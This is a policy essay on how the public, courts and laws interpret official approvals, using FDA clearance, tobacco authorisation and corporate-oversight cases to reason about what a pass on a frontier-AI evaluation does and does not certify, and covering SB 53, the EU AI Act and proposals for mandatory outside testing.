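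The FDA evidently expects people to confuse these terms, but none of the surveys above measured what people think "cleared" means. Dhruva and colleagues reported doctors' understanding of the device "approval process", a phrase that does not separate premarket approval (PMA) from 510(k) clearance. Only 17% of doctors claimed a moderate grasp of device regulation, which suggests, but does not show, that few patients know the difference.

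### Experiments with official wording

Surveys measure people's views of an agency in general. In an experiment, researchers can test the effect of one official word by giving everyone the same facts and adding the word for only some of them.

The FDA calls some drugs "breakthrough" therapies if preliminary evidence suggests they may substantially improve on existing treatments. The label speeds up a drug's development but does not mean the drug has been proved to work better. *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015) tested how people respond to the word when they read about a lung cancer drug. According to The Rheumatologist, participants read that tumours shrank in about half of the patients, that the effect lasted seven months, and that side effects included nausea and vomiting.

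Some participants also read that the drug was a "breakthrough" or that it was "promising". About 25% of them thought it "very effective", compared with 11% of those who saw only the facts, according to Fierce Pharma's report on the *JAMA* study. Up to 60% called the evidence "strong", compared with 43% of the facts-only group. These are large differences for a single word, especially since everyone could read what the drug had done.

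In the experiment, "promising" raised people's opinions even though it is not an official category. People may therefore respond to "breakthrough" more because it sounds like praise than because it is an official status. The FDA itself uses both words. AJMC's *Dissecting the Patient Perception of FDA's Breakthrough Designation* (2015) reported that every FDA announcement approving a drug with breakthrough status used "breakthrough", and almost half used "promising".

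E-cigarettes provide a better test of how people interpret permission to sell, because the FDA's permission does not mean that they are safe. The agency weighs the benefit to smokers who might switch against the risk that other people will start, so it can authorise a product that would harm a non-smoker. In *The impact of exposure to FDA e-cigarette authorization messages on product perceptions*, Wackowski, Jeong and colleagues (2024) tested 866 adult smokers and 859 people aged 15 to 20, divided into five groups. One group saw an advertisement for a fictitious brand that did not mention the FDA. Three groups saw versions with the words "authorized for sale by FDA", shown as plain text, with an "approved" stamp or with the agency's logo. The fifth group saw the first advertisement and a made-up news item about the authorisation.

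About 40% of participants agreed that the claim made them think the product was safe to use, while 14–19% said it made them more interested in trying it. Smokers who read the news item rated the product as slightly less harmful relative to cigarettes than the control group did, but no version changed smokers' interest in it. Young people who had already tried e-cigarettes were more open to using the product if they saw the logo. Their estimated odds were 6.3 times as high, but the confidence interval ran from 1.7 to 23.9, so the true effect could be modest or very large.

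These results differ partly because the questions differed. People who agree that a claim "makes me think" a product is safe are describing their own reasoning, and some will agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement. Comparing randomised groups avoids this problem. The 40% figure is good evidence that many people connect authorisation with safety, but weaker evidence that the claim changed what they believed.

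La Capria, Hamilton-Moseley and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of FDA-authorized e-cigarettes and use interest among young adults*, interviewed 25 people aged 18 to 29 who did not use tobacco. Many took authorisation to mean approval, and mentioned "quality control", a "vetting process" and "lab testing". Most thought that authorised products were less harmful than the others they saw around them, but they were no keener to use them, mainly because they didn't want any e-cigarette. One woman was confused that the FDA could authorise something that seemed so harmful, which makes sense if she assumed that authorisation certifies safety.

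Even the interviewers mixed up these terms in their paper. They explain the e-cigarette process correctly in the introduction, but in the discussion they describe authorisation as granted in "urgent circumstances" and cite the FDA's page on emergency use of medical products, which is authorised through a separate process.

An older tobacco experiment is weaker evidence than its conclusions suggest. Popova and Ling (2014), in *Nonsmokers' responses to new warning labels on smokeless tobacco and electronic cigarettes*, randomly assigned 483 American adults who did not use tobacco to six groups. One group saw tobacco advertisements marked "FDA Approved", a phrase that US law bans from tobacco marketing. Another saw a milder label, proposed by a tobacco company, stating that no tobacco product is safe but that this one carries substantially lower risks than cigarettes. The other four groups saw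 one of two warnings, no label, or advertisements for ordinary goods such as phones.

After seeing an "FDA Approved" label, people rated the harm of snus, a tobacco pouch placed in the mouth, at 6.98 on a nine-point scale, down from 7.44. This drop is small (a quarter of a standard deviation) and might be chance, because the overall test found no significant difference between the six groups in how much opinions of snus changed. The label made no significant difference to ratings of moist snuff or e-cigarettes. The company's label lowered the perceived harm of moist snuff by a similar amount, but not that of snus or e-cigarettes. Popova and Ling concluded that the two labels have similar effects, though each changed opinions of a different product. Neither label changed how many people asked for a free sample.

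In these tobacco studies, official wording changed some beliefs about a product but had little effect on whether people wanted it, partly because most participants had already made up their minds about tobacco. A company choosing between two AI models usually intends to buy one of them, so a small change in belief could more easily change its decision.

### A label for a medical AI tool

The experiment closest to the AI case is about a medical device. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 American volunteers labels for an imaginary smartwatch and phone app that uses AI to detect an irregular heartbeat. In one task, participants compared 16 pairs of labels and chose which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The table shows how many percentage points each label change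 added to the chance that people would choose that device.

| Change to the label | Would trust more | Would be likelier to use |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions regulatory approval | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High accuracy instead of low | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Mentions that a clinician checks the results | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Mentions the benefit over usual care | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Shares data only if the patient opts in | 9.0 | 10.9 |
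| Mentions endorsement by medical experts | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| External validation instead of internal | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Proactive safety audits instead of reactive ones | 0.1 (not significant) | 0.7 (not significant) |

Mentioning that a medical AI device had regulatory approval raised trust about as much as changing its accuracy from low to high. It raised trust seven times as much as mentioning external validation, which means testing the device on patients from outside the group used to develop it. External validation is some of the best evidence that a device will work in a new hospital, but most patients have no reason to know that, and they may have assumed that a regulator would check such things for them.

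In the other task, participants rated four labels one at a time. A mention of approval made them likelier to agree that the label gave them all the information they needed (odds ratio 2.05). An odds ratio of this size would raise agreement from, say, 50% to about 67%. No other item on the label had as large an effect on this question. But mentioning approval did not clearly make people find the label more useful for deciding whether to use the device in their own care (odds ratio 1.11, confidence interval 0.87 to 1.43).

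Approval also made people less likely to want a second opinion, with an odds ratio of 0.63. In a group where two thirds would otherwise have sought one, that would lower the share to about 56%. This may be reasonable if regulators check such devices well. For a frontier model, a second opinion would be the buyer's own testing. A model's passing a test for help with bioweapons is no reason for a hospital to skip testing whether it invents dosages.

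Mentioning approval raised trust by 25.1 points among people with high health literacy, compared with 13.6 points among people with low health literacy. The high-literacy group also responded more strongly to the accuracy figures, so they may have read the labels more carefully, and the result does not show that they were more gullible. But it does count against the assumption that capable readers will discount an official endorsement.

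The study has important limits. The volunteers came from a registry of people interested in health research, and 78% had at least a bachelor's degree. They were told that their own doctor had recommended the device, which probably raised trust in every version. A real regulator's decision is also evidence about a device, so responding to approval is not in itself an error. To show an error, an experiment would have to find that people trust a narrow approval as much as a broad one.

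### Whether trust follows the scope of a label

Zhu and colleagues compared a label that mentioned approval with one that did not, and found that official backing raises trust in a medical AI tool. They did not vary what the approval covered, and they treated clearance, approval and certification as one category, so their results do not show whether trust would fall if people learned from the label that the regulator had checked only one function.

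A tobacco experiment comes closer to testing this. The FDA authorised the maker of IQOS, a device that heats tobacco instead of burning it, to claim that IQOS reduces users' exposure to harmful chemicals. The claim covers only exposure, although lower exposure may eventually lead to less disease. Berg, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of FDA endorsement and modified risk versus exposure messaging*, showed advertisements with and without this claim to 1,128 American and 1,094 Israeli adults.

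The exposure claim lowered people's estimates of both exposure and disease risk, although it was only about exposure. The odds of giving a higher rating fell by about 25% for exposure and 19% for disease. The inference about disease had some basis, since less exposure to a poison usually does less harm, but the claim didn't specify how much less. People did make some distinction between exposure and risk, because an explicit claim of reduced risk lowered their estimates of harm a little further.

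Berg and colleagues also tested two statements about the FDA's role, comparing each with a version that had no such statement. They report an effect for one statement on one of the five outcomes. People who read that "FDA concluded that IQOS is a better choice for adult smokers" were slightly more likely to suggest IQOS to smokers (odds ratio 1.19). This statement includes a verdict as well as the agency's name, so the verdict may explain the effect.

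A reader who learns that a model was below the threshold for hacking could conclude in the same way that the model is generally well behaved. The IQOS result makes this more plausible. But inferring disease risk from exposure is a much smaller leap than inferring, say, the reliability of medical advice from hacking ability, and people might not make the larger one.

### Do explanations correct the mistake?

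Schwartz and Woloshin tested in a 2011 trial whether a brief explanation would help people choose between drugs. In one example, participants chose between a drug shown to reduce heart attacks and one shown only to lower cholesterol, which is a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. In another, they chose between a heartburn drug approved eight years earlier and a new one, whose rarer side effects might not yet be known.

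Participants who read a short explanation of the uncertainty were more likely to choose the drug that doctors knew more about. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* reports that explanations that only described the uncertainty worked as well as those that told people what to do. It adds that people can make better choices even if they misunderstand what FDA approval means. This is encouraging because adding two sentences to a label is much easier than teaching the public how an agency works.

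Cherla's study at the London School of Economics found a similar result when people learned about specific weaknesses in the evidence for a new drug. Learning that the FDA had approved the drug based on an unvalidated surrogate, a measure that nobody had shown to predict real benefit, changed their decisions by 14.6 percentage points, and learning that the size of the benefit was uncertain changed them by 12 points. Participants were also strongly interested in hearing about such uncertainties.

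A capability evaluation uses proxy tasks much as a drug trial uses surrogate outcomes. For the fictitious model Larch, the equivalent explanation might read: "Testers used practice targets, and nobody has shown that a model that fails on these would also fail against a real hospital." The disclaimer that US AISI and UK AISI attached to their o1 results was much more general. The drug trials suggest that a specific explanation would change more decisions than a general disclaimer, though they did not compare the two.

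Findings on health claims for foods and supplements are more mixed. US companies may advertise a link between a food and a lower risk of disease even if the evidence is weak, provided they add a disclaimer. One disclaimer for calcium reads, "FDA concludes that there is little scientific evidence to support this claim." *Qualified Health Claim Language affects Purchase Intentions for Green Tea Products* (Berhaupt-Glickstein, Hooker and Hallman, 2019) cites earlier research which found that most American consumers misread such claims as statements about the product's quality.

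The study's own results were more favourable to disclaimers. Each of 1,335 adults aged 55 or over read one of seven versions of a claim. Half read that green tea might reduce the risk of cancer. The rest read the same wording about an unfamiliar fruit juice and an invented disease, so that they could not rely on prior knowledge. On a scale from 0 to 12, participants rated the evidence at about 2 on average, which matches the FDA's lowest grade. Most would not buy the drink based on the claim.

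The wording still made a difference. A green tea company wrote three of the claims, which the FDA rejected as scientifically inaccurate. The FDA wrote three others, which the courts found too technical, and a federal court wrote the last. The company's versions led people to think the evidence was stronger and made them more willing to buy. Sellers can be expected to describe weak evidence more favorably than regulators do, so it matters who writes the summary of an evaluation, and for frontier models the developer usually does.

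Familiarity with the product affected willingness to buy more than the wording of the claim did. Calculated from the published statistics, the difference between green tea and the unfamiliar juice explains about 9% of the variation in willingness to buy, while the differences among the seven claims explain about 4%. Some buyers of AI models have used earlier versions for years, so a careful disclaimer might have less effect on them than the drug trials suggest.

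These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the drug explanations gave people a reason to prefer one available option over another, while the food disclaimers described weak evidence without offering an alternative. A buyer comparing two frontier models is closer to the drug case, provided both developers publish comparable results.

### Testing whether decision-makers understand

All these experiments measured what people believed or chose after reading a label. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose testing instead whether the person responsible for a decision understands the argument behind it. They argue that a well-written safety case used to be good evidence that its writers understood the system, but that this is becoming less true because companies are under pressure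 to release quickly and AI can now generate coherent-looking documents that no one has understood.

Under the proposal, a decision-maker writes a Personal Understanding Statement, which claims that their understanding is sufficient for the decision. The statement has to cover four subjects:

- the argument that the system is safe to deploy
- the system and the setting where people will use it
- the decision and its context
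- the reasons for framing the decision in that way.

For each subject, the decision-maker has to show they can explain it, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They also have to list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

Suppose a director has to approve the release of Larch, a model that passed because it solved only 21 of 60 hacking tasks, below the threshold of 30. Someone could test the director's ability to predict by asking what would probably happen to the score if an attacker spent ten times as much on computing. They could test the director's ability to challenge the argument by asking how a model that failed every task might still help a criminal get into a hospital. A director who understood the evaluation could answer both questions without knowing how to write malware, but one who had read only "Larch passed" could answer neither.

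The proposal also requires people to identify what the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are not strictly true but are close enough for the purpose. One example is treating a simulated network as if it were a hospital. The director may keep the simplification but must know about it and be able to defend it for this decision.

Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. They showed that they could devise suitable tests for each subject and ability, but they did not give the tests to any decision-makers, so it is unknown whether a high score would lead to better decisions or whether busy directors would tolerate the process. An assistant or an AI model could draft a convincing statement for someone who understands very little. The tests would be more useful than the statement, especially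 if somebody else chose the questions and the director had to answer them in person.

The researchers also found that customers would benefit from safety cases for the general-purpose models they build into their own products, but that developers do not currently provide them. Buyers may therefore not have a complete argument for a model's safety to study.

### From patients to directors and regulators

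None of the surveys or experiments described here tested how company directors, regulators or corporate buyers read the results of an AI evaluation. These studies therefore cannot show whether, or how often, such people treat a pass as a safety certification. They provide only indirect evidence of how likely that mistake is.

The results for doctors and pharmacists are the most relevant because they have years of training and rely on official decisions at work. Doctors reported understanding device regulation much less well than drug regulation, which suggests that expertise in one system does not necessarily carry over to another. A director who knows financial audits well may similarly struggle to interpret a system card. Dangerous capability evaluations are also newer than either FDA system and have no common standard to learn.

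However, there are reasons to expect professionals to do better than the patients in these experiments. A large company can pay specialists to read the full system card, question the developer and run its own tests. The people in the experiments had only a few minutes and a short label, and they faced no consequences for choosing badly. A regulator who must defend a decision publicly has a strong reason to find out what a result covers. These advantages help only if professionals use them, and the medical AI study suggests that mentioning official approval can make people feel they already know enough.

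A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could give several hundred directors and purchasing managers the same facts about a fictitious model and randomly vary one sentence. Some would read that the model "passed government safety testing", others that it "scored below the threshold on a test of hacking ability", and a third group would read the second sentence plus an explanation of what the test left out. The researchers would then ask participants which uses the result supports and whether they would still pay for their own tests. If fewer people in the first group than in the second would still pay, that would be evidence that the wording of a pass leads professionals to skip checks they still need.

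## How courts and laws treat a passed check

When a product that passed an official check injures someone, a court must decide how much the check should count. American judges have done this for decades in lawsuits over medical devices, and more recently when shareholders sued the directors of companies whose products had killed people. Those rulings are only a guide to what might happen with AI. Lawmakers are still writing the rules for AI, and some want to give a pass more legal weight than these judges did.

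### A cleared pacemaker lead

In October 1982 Medtronic told the FDA that it planned to sell a new pacemaker lead, the part that carries electrical signals to the heart. By the end of November the agency had found the lead substantially equivalent to those already on sale. Lora Lohr received one in 1987. Her pacemaker failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause, and she and her husband sued Medtronic in Florida.

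Medtronic replied that federal law barred the lawsuit. The federal medical device statute prohibits states from imposing a safety "requirement" that differs from the federal ones. Medtronic argued that clearance amounted to a federal requirement for the lead's design, so a Florida jury could not find that design negligent.

In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument. The opinion quotes a lower court's summary that the 510(k) process "is focused on equivalence, not safety". The FDA had compared the lead with older ones, but nobody had formally reviewed its design for safety. In the 1980s the agency spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 hours on a premarket approval (PMA). The justices also noted that Congress had allowed clearance so that new devices could compete on equal terms with those already on sale in 1976.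 The makers of the older devices could be sued over their designs, so Medtronic could be too.

The Lohrs won only the right to continue their case, since the Court did not decide whether the lead was defective. The FDA had also cleared the lead before a 1990 change in the law let the agency demand more evidence.

The Court reached the opposite result for premarket approval, the stricter review, in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). Once the FDA approves a device this way, the manufacturer must make it as approved. The Court held that premarket approval therefore creates federal requirements, so patients generally cannot use state law to argue that an approved device should have had a different design. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal rules. The manufacturer's legal protection therefore depends on how much the regulator examined.

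### Whether a jury should hear about clearance

A manufacturer that cannot block a lawsuit may still want to tell the jury that its product was cleared. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on whether it can do so in *Cisson v. C. R. Bard, Inc.* (2016). In 2009 a surgeon implanted Bard's Avaulta Plus, a surgical mesh, in Donna Cisson. The mesh caused her severe pain, and a later operation could not remove all of the mesh. At trial, the judge refused to let Bard tell the jury that it had complied with the 510(k) process. The jury awarded Cisson $250,000 in compensation and $1.75 million in punitive damages. It was the first verdict from a group of more than 70,000 mesh cases.

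The judge had excluded the evidence partly under Federal Rule of Evidence 403, which lets a court keep out relevant evidence if the danger of misleading or confusing the jury substantially outweighs its value. Bard planned to describe the FDA's review as "thorough" and "robust". Cisson planned to reply that this wildly exaggerated the process and that Bard had not told the FDA everything it should have. The judge expected a "mini-trial" lasting hours or days, after which jurors might wrongly conclude that compliance proved the mesh was safe.

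Bard had some good arguments on appeal. Under Georgia law, which applied to the case, the test is whether a manufacturer acted reasonably in choosing a design, and following the regulator's process is some evidence that it did. Bard could also cite the FDA's view that its 510(k) decisions take safety into account. Finally, Bard thought it unfair that Cisson could attack the mesh's safety while the company could not mention the FDA, which had let the mesh onto the market.

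The appeals court accepted that the process is "certainly not a rubber stamp", but thought clearance showed little specific about the mesh's safety. It gave little weight to the FDA's description of its own process, because the Supreme Court had treated clearance as an exemption from safety review both in *Lohr* and in 2008. The appeals court's view seems right when a jury has to judge one design, because a general assurance that reviewers keep safety in mind does not help jurors decide whether the pores in this mesh were too small.

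Bard's argument was stronger on punitive damages, which in Georgia require something like wilful misconduct or conscious indifference. Georgia's courts accept that following regulations tends to show a company did not behave that badly. The Fourth Circuit replied that choosing clearance might count against Bard, because the company had picked the less demanding route. This is rather harsh, since Congress created that route and most manufacturers take it.

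*Cisson* does not bar such evidence from every trial. The Fourth Circuit wrote that a judge may let a jury hear 510(k) evidence but does not have to, and appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's decision under Rule 403.

A federal judge in Arizona did let jurors hear about clearance in *Booker v. C. R. Bard* (2018), which involved the same manufacturer and Georgia law again, but concerned a filter for blood clots. The judge reasoned that much of what Bard had done made little sense without that evidence, and that an instruction could explain the limits of the clearance process if necessary. The jury rejected the claims about the filter's design, but found that Bard had negligently failed to warn of its risks and awarded punitive damages. One trial can't show how jurors usually understand clearance, but this jury evidently did not treat it as a complete answer to the claims.

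Both rulings reflect a general rule of American product liability law, set out in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. A product that violates a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses. Compliance is evidence in the manufacturer's favour, but a jury can still find the product defective.

A judge who applied *Cisson* to a frontier model would probably ask how closely the test matched the harm. If a criminal used the fictitious model Larch to hack into a hospital's network, Larch's score on 60 hacking tasks would be highly relevant. If Larch invented a dosage that injured a patient, the score would be irrelevant, but a jury that heard "passed government testing" might still give it weight. The experiments on official wording suggest that the judge in *Cisson* had reason to worry about this.

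### What directors must do beyond compliance

Most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's courts define what their directors owe shareholders. Directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company, a duty that lawyers call *Caremark* after a 1996 case. To win a *Caremark* claim, shareholders must show that the board had no reporting system or consciously ignored the one it had, and that it acted in bad faith. Judges have called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win on.

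*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a Delaware Supreme Court decision, concerned the ice cream company Blue Bell. In 2015 its products infected eight people with listeria, and three of them died. A shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received warnings for years, but the board's minutes did not mention them.

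The directors pointed to the checks the company had passed. Federal and state regulators inspected the plants, Blue Bell had safety manuals, and outside auditors visited from time to time. The court answered that compliance showed only that managers were following standard requirements "in a nominal way", not that the directors had set up any way to learn about food safety themselves. The inspection results went to management but not to the board.

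The court still gave outside checks some weight. Boards usually defeat these claims, and the opinion lists what tends to help them: a relevant committee, regular reports on the main risks, or the board's own use of outside monitors, auditors or consultants. The law also does not require a board's risk-reporting system to work. Delaware courts had dismissed a claim against General Motors' directors because the board had such a system, even though the company's failures had led to customers' deaths.

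The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) applied the same reasoning to an official certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified Boeing's 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

Boeing's directors argued that they had overseen safety by "monitoring the progress of the FAA's extensive certification review". The judge found that they had followed certification mainly to see when they could deliver planes and collect revenue. After the first crash, the chief executive assured the board that the plane was safe, citing the "rigorous test program" behind its certificate. The judge called the information behind these assurances unreliable.

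The complaint explains why the certificate was a poor guide. Boeing had designed the MAX as a derivative of an older 737, so the FAA needed to certify only the changes, much as regulators compare a new medical device with its predicate. Boeing gave the FAA a safety assessment of MCAS in 2014 but did not update it after changing the software so that a signal from one sensor could trigger MCAS. The board was therefore relying on a review that had not covered the changed software.

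The judge also had evidence that Boeing's directors knew what better oversight looked like. After the second crash, one recalled in an email that board meetings at Medtronic, where he had also served, began with product quality and safety, before finances. The board first heard from the engineering and safety heads of Boeing's commercial aircraft business in April 2019, a month after the second crash.

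Both opinions decided only whether the shareholders could proceed, so the judges took the allegations as true. Boeing's case then settled for $237.5 million, as JD Supra reported, and no court decided whether its directors had acted in bad faith.

### A board that hears only that the model passed

Neither opinion mentions AI, so applying them to it is an inference. Suppose Larch's developer never puts dangerous capabilities on the board's agenda, and the chief executive mentions before launch that the model passed its evaluations. If someone later uses Larch to shut down hospitals and the company loses billions of dollars, the directors would be in much the same position as Blue Bell's. They would know that the model had been checked, but would have had no system for learning about the check's weaknesses.

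The directors would be much safer from liability if a committee regularly received the evaluation reports, including unfavourable results and the testers' doubts about elicitation. They would probably be safer even if the evaluation turned out to be wrong, because Delaware courts ask whether directors tried to stay informed. Hiring an outside evaluator who reports to the board would also help. This part of the law therefore already gives directors a reason to commission good tests.

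A developer's directors could also argue that no law required their model to resist misuse. *Caremark* claims usually concern compliance with the law, and Delaware courts are reluctant to hold directors liable for ordinary business risks that turned out badly. In 2009, for example, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against Citigroup's directors over billions of dollars in losses on subprime mortgages. The directors' defence becomes weaker as governments pass laws that require developers to manage catastrophic risk.

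### Telling buyers that a product is approved

In the letter that cleared Medtronic's pacemaker lead, the FDA warned that clearance did "not in any way denote official FDA approval of your device". The agency added that any statement giving the impression of official approval because Medtronic had followed the notification rules would be misleading and count as misbranding. *Lohr* quotes the letter as further proof that clearance was not a safety finding.

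The same rule appears in the Code of Federal Regulations at 21 CFR 807.97. It covers both a company that has only submitted a 510(k) application and one whose device the FDA has found substantially equivalent. Selling a misbranded device is illegal, and the government can ask a court to seize the devices or stop their sale.

The regulation's main advantage is that it classifies this kind of claim as misleading in advance, so the FDA does not have to prove that a particular surgeon believed it, and the manufacturer can't defend itself by showing that the device works well. But the rule restrains only companies, so a journalist can still write that the FDA "approved" a cleared device. There is also no evidence that the rule has helped buyers understand clearance better.

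No AI law in California, New York or the European Union has an exact equivalent for frontier models. The closest provision is in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), which forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's RAISE Act contains a similar prohibition.

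Suppose Larch's developer advertises the model as "government-approved" because a federal agency tested it and did not object. A rule like the FDA's would make that advertisement unlawful however safe Larch was. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general would have to show that the advertisement was materially misleading about catastrophic risk, and the developer could reply that it had reasonably believed what it wrote. If the developer instead claimed that a hacking test showed Larch was fit for use with patients, SB 53 would probably not apply, because the claim is not about catastrophic risk. General laws against deceptive advertising might still cover it.

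Under the European Union's AI Act, makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, must put the CE mark on them to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Authorities can act against a maker that uses the mark improperly. General-purpose models do not carry the mark.

A version of the FDA's rule for AI would be short and easy to comply with. It could establish that a government's test of a model, or its decision not to object, is not official approval, and bar developers from suggesting otherwise. It would not have stopped officials from using "approve" about Claude Fable 5, because the ban would apply only to developers.

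### What AI laws attach to an evaluation

A law can use a test in at least three ways. It can require testing, presume that a developer who meets a certain standard is complying, or let a developer use a pass as a defence when someone sues.

| Law | Is testing a duty? | Is there a presumption of compliance? | Is a pass a defence against an injury claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Yes, but only for following official harmonised standards | No |
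| California's SB 53 | Indirectly, because large developers must publish a method for assessing catastrophic risk and follow it | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Indirectly, as in California | No | No |

EU law imposes the most direct duty. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks they find. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how, and developers who sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance. Only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, provide a formal presumption of compliance.

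These benefits depend on how a developer tests and manages risk, so a good score is neither necessary nor sufficient to receive them. A company whose model shows a dangerous capability can comply by reporting it and adding adequate safeguards, but a company that gets a low capability score from a careless test may be breaking the law.

Like 510(k), the code lets developers rely on a comparison with an existing product. Signatories normally have to bring in independent outside evaluators, but they can skip this if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model that was on the market before the code's publication can serve as the reference if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The American device law of 1976 similarly allowed devices already on the market to serve as the comparison for new ones.

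The code's comparison is stricter than the FDA's, however. The new model must not score meaningfully higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, so a much more capable release should not qualify. Small increases within the margin of error could still add up over several releases, much as small differences can add up across a chain of predicate devices.

California leaves more to the developer. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds and assess catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the state does not set the thresholds, so a company can reduce its risk of a violation by promising little. The graders found that companies often write that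 they "may consider" serious steps, and such commitments would be very hard to enforce.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, which would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments removed that ban. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

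AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) found that California, New York and Illinois have built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these measures requires an outsider to test the model. Massachusetts might be the first state to require such testing, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026). In July its Senate voted for an economic development bill that would have independent evaluators check the strongest models for catastrophic risks. The House version has no such provision, and negotiators had not agreed on a final text by early December. The bill expires unless both chambers pass it by 5 January 2027.

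State laws may also be temporary. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports on a proposal in Congress to override them for three years. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a separate House bill that could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI. Until Congress passes such a law, California's choices matter well beyond the state, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues in its study of how California is implementing SB 53.

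Europe's rules on injury claims have the same imbalance as America's. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, but following the rules creates no presumption that a product is free of defects.

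### Should a pass protect a developer from lawsuits?

SB 813, a 2025 California bill that did not become law, would have moved away from this pattern. The state would have authorised private bodies to certify AI models and check on them afterwards. A developer sued over an injury or property damage could then have raised its certificate as a defence, an arrangement lawyers call a safe harbour.

Supporters of a safe harbour argue that the risk of lawsuits can discourage testing. If a company tests its model and finds a danger, an injured person's lawyer can later show the record to a jury, whereas a company that never tested has no such record. In *Cisson*, the plaintiff used a supplier's warning in Bard's files to show that the company had ignored signs of danger. Fear of this could lead developers to test less or write less down, and protecting those who test properly would encourage them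 to test and keep records. Supporters also expect specialist certifiers to update their standards faster than legislators can, and small companies to know in advance what they have to do.

The main objection to a safe harbour is that it rewards developers for passing rather than for testing well. Larch's score moved much closer to the threshold after its testers fixed their setup. If a score below the threshold protected the company from lawsuits, the company would have a strong financial reason to stop after the first run. Certifiers that depend on developers for fees would face a similar temptation, because developers could take their business to whichever certifier passed the most models.

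A certificate could also protect a company from claims about harms that nobody tested for. Developers evaluate models for a few kinds of catastrophe, while people are far more likely to sue over bad medical advice, lost data or a chatbot that encouraged self-harm. After release, the threat of a lawsuit still gives the company a reason to look for new problems and fix them. A safe harbour weakens that reason as the evaluation starts to go out of date.

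The stricter route for medical devices shows the harm this does even when the check is demanding. Since *Riegel*, manufacturers of approved devices have had strong protection against claims about their design. Yet about a third of the high-risk devices that Mooghali and colleagues studied later had serious recalls, mostly for faults that were present during the FDA's review. Some patients will have been injured by such a device and had no one to sue. Michigan went further with drugs and barred most injury claims over FDA-approved ones for almost three decades. It repealed that law in 2023.

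A narrower safe harbour would answer some of these objections. It could protect a developer only against claims about the threats tested, for the version tested and until a stated date, and the developer could lose it by withholding results from the evaluator. But a court would have to examine the evaluation closely to decide whether the protection applied. The judge in *Cisson* wanted to avoid that kind of mini-trial, though it would be easier to justify where the quality of the test was the central question. Another option is to protect the act of testing, for example by limiting how plaintiffs can use results that a developer promptly published and acted on. Developers would then have less reason to avoid testing, and a good score would gain no legal value.

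### Proposals for mandatory outside testing

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for compulsory testing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, alongside a legislative framework from the company. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons and other risks, and that the government could stop dangerous releases. The proposal goes well beyond Executive Order 14409, under which testing is voluntary.

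OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compared the two and found that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release, whereas Anthropic's plan, modelled on the FAA, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The institute also thought that most of what OpenAI's plan needed did not exist yet, including threshold definitions and organisations able to carry out the assessments.

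On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added more detail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles:

- Developers would have to assess their models' risks.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A speed limit would stop AI from improving itself without enough human control.
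- The government could slow the most advanced development more generally.

All five are duties or limits, and none offers protection from lawsuits. SB 813 would have used a legal reward to persuade developers to seek certification, while Amodei would require the tests, so no reward would be needed. A pass would allow the model's release but would not settle who pays if the model causes harm.

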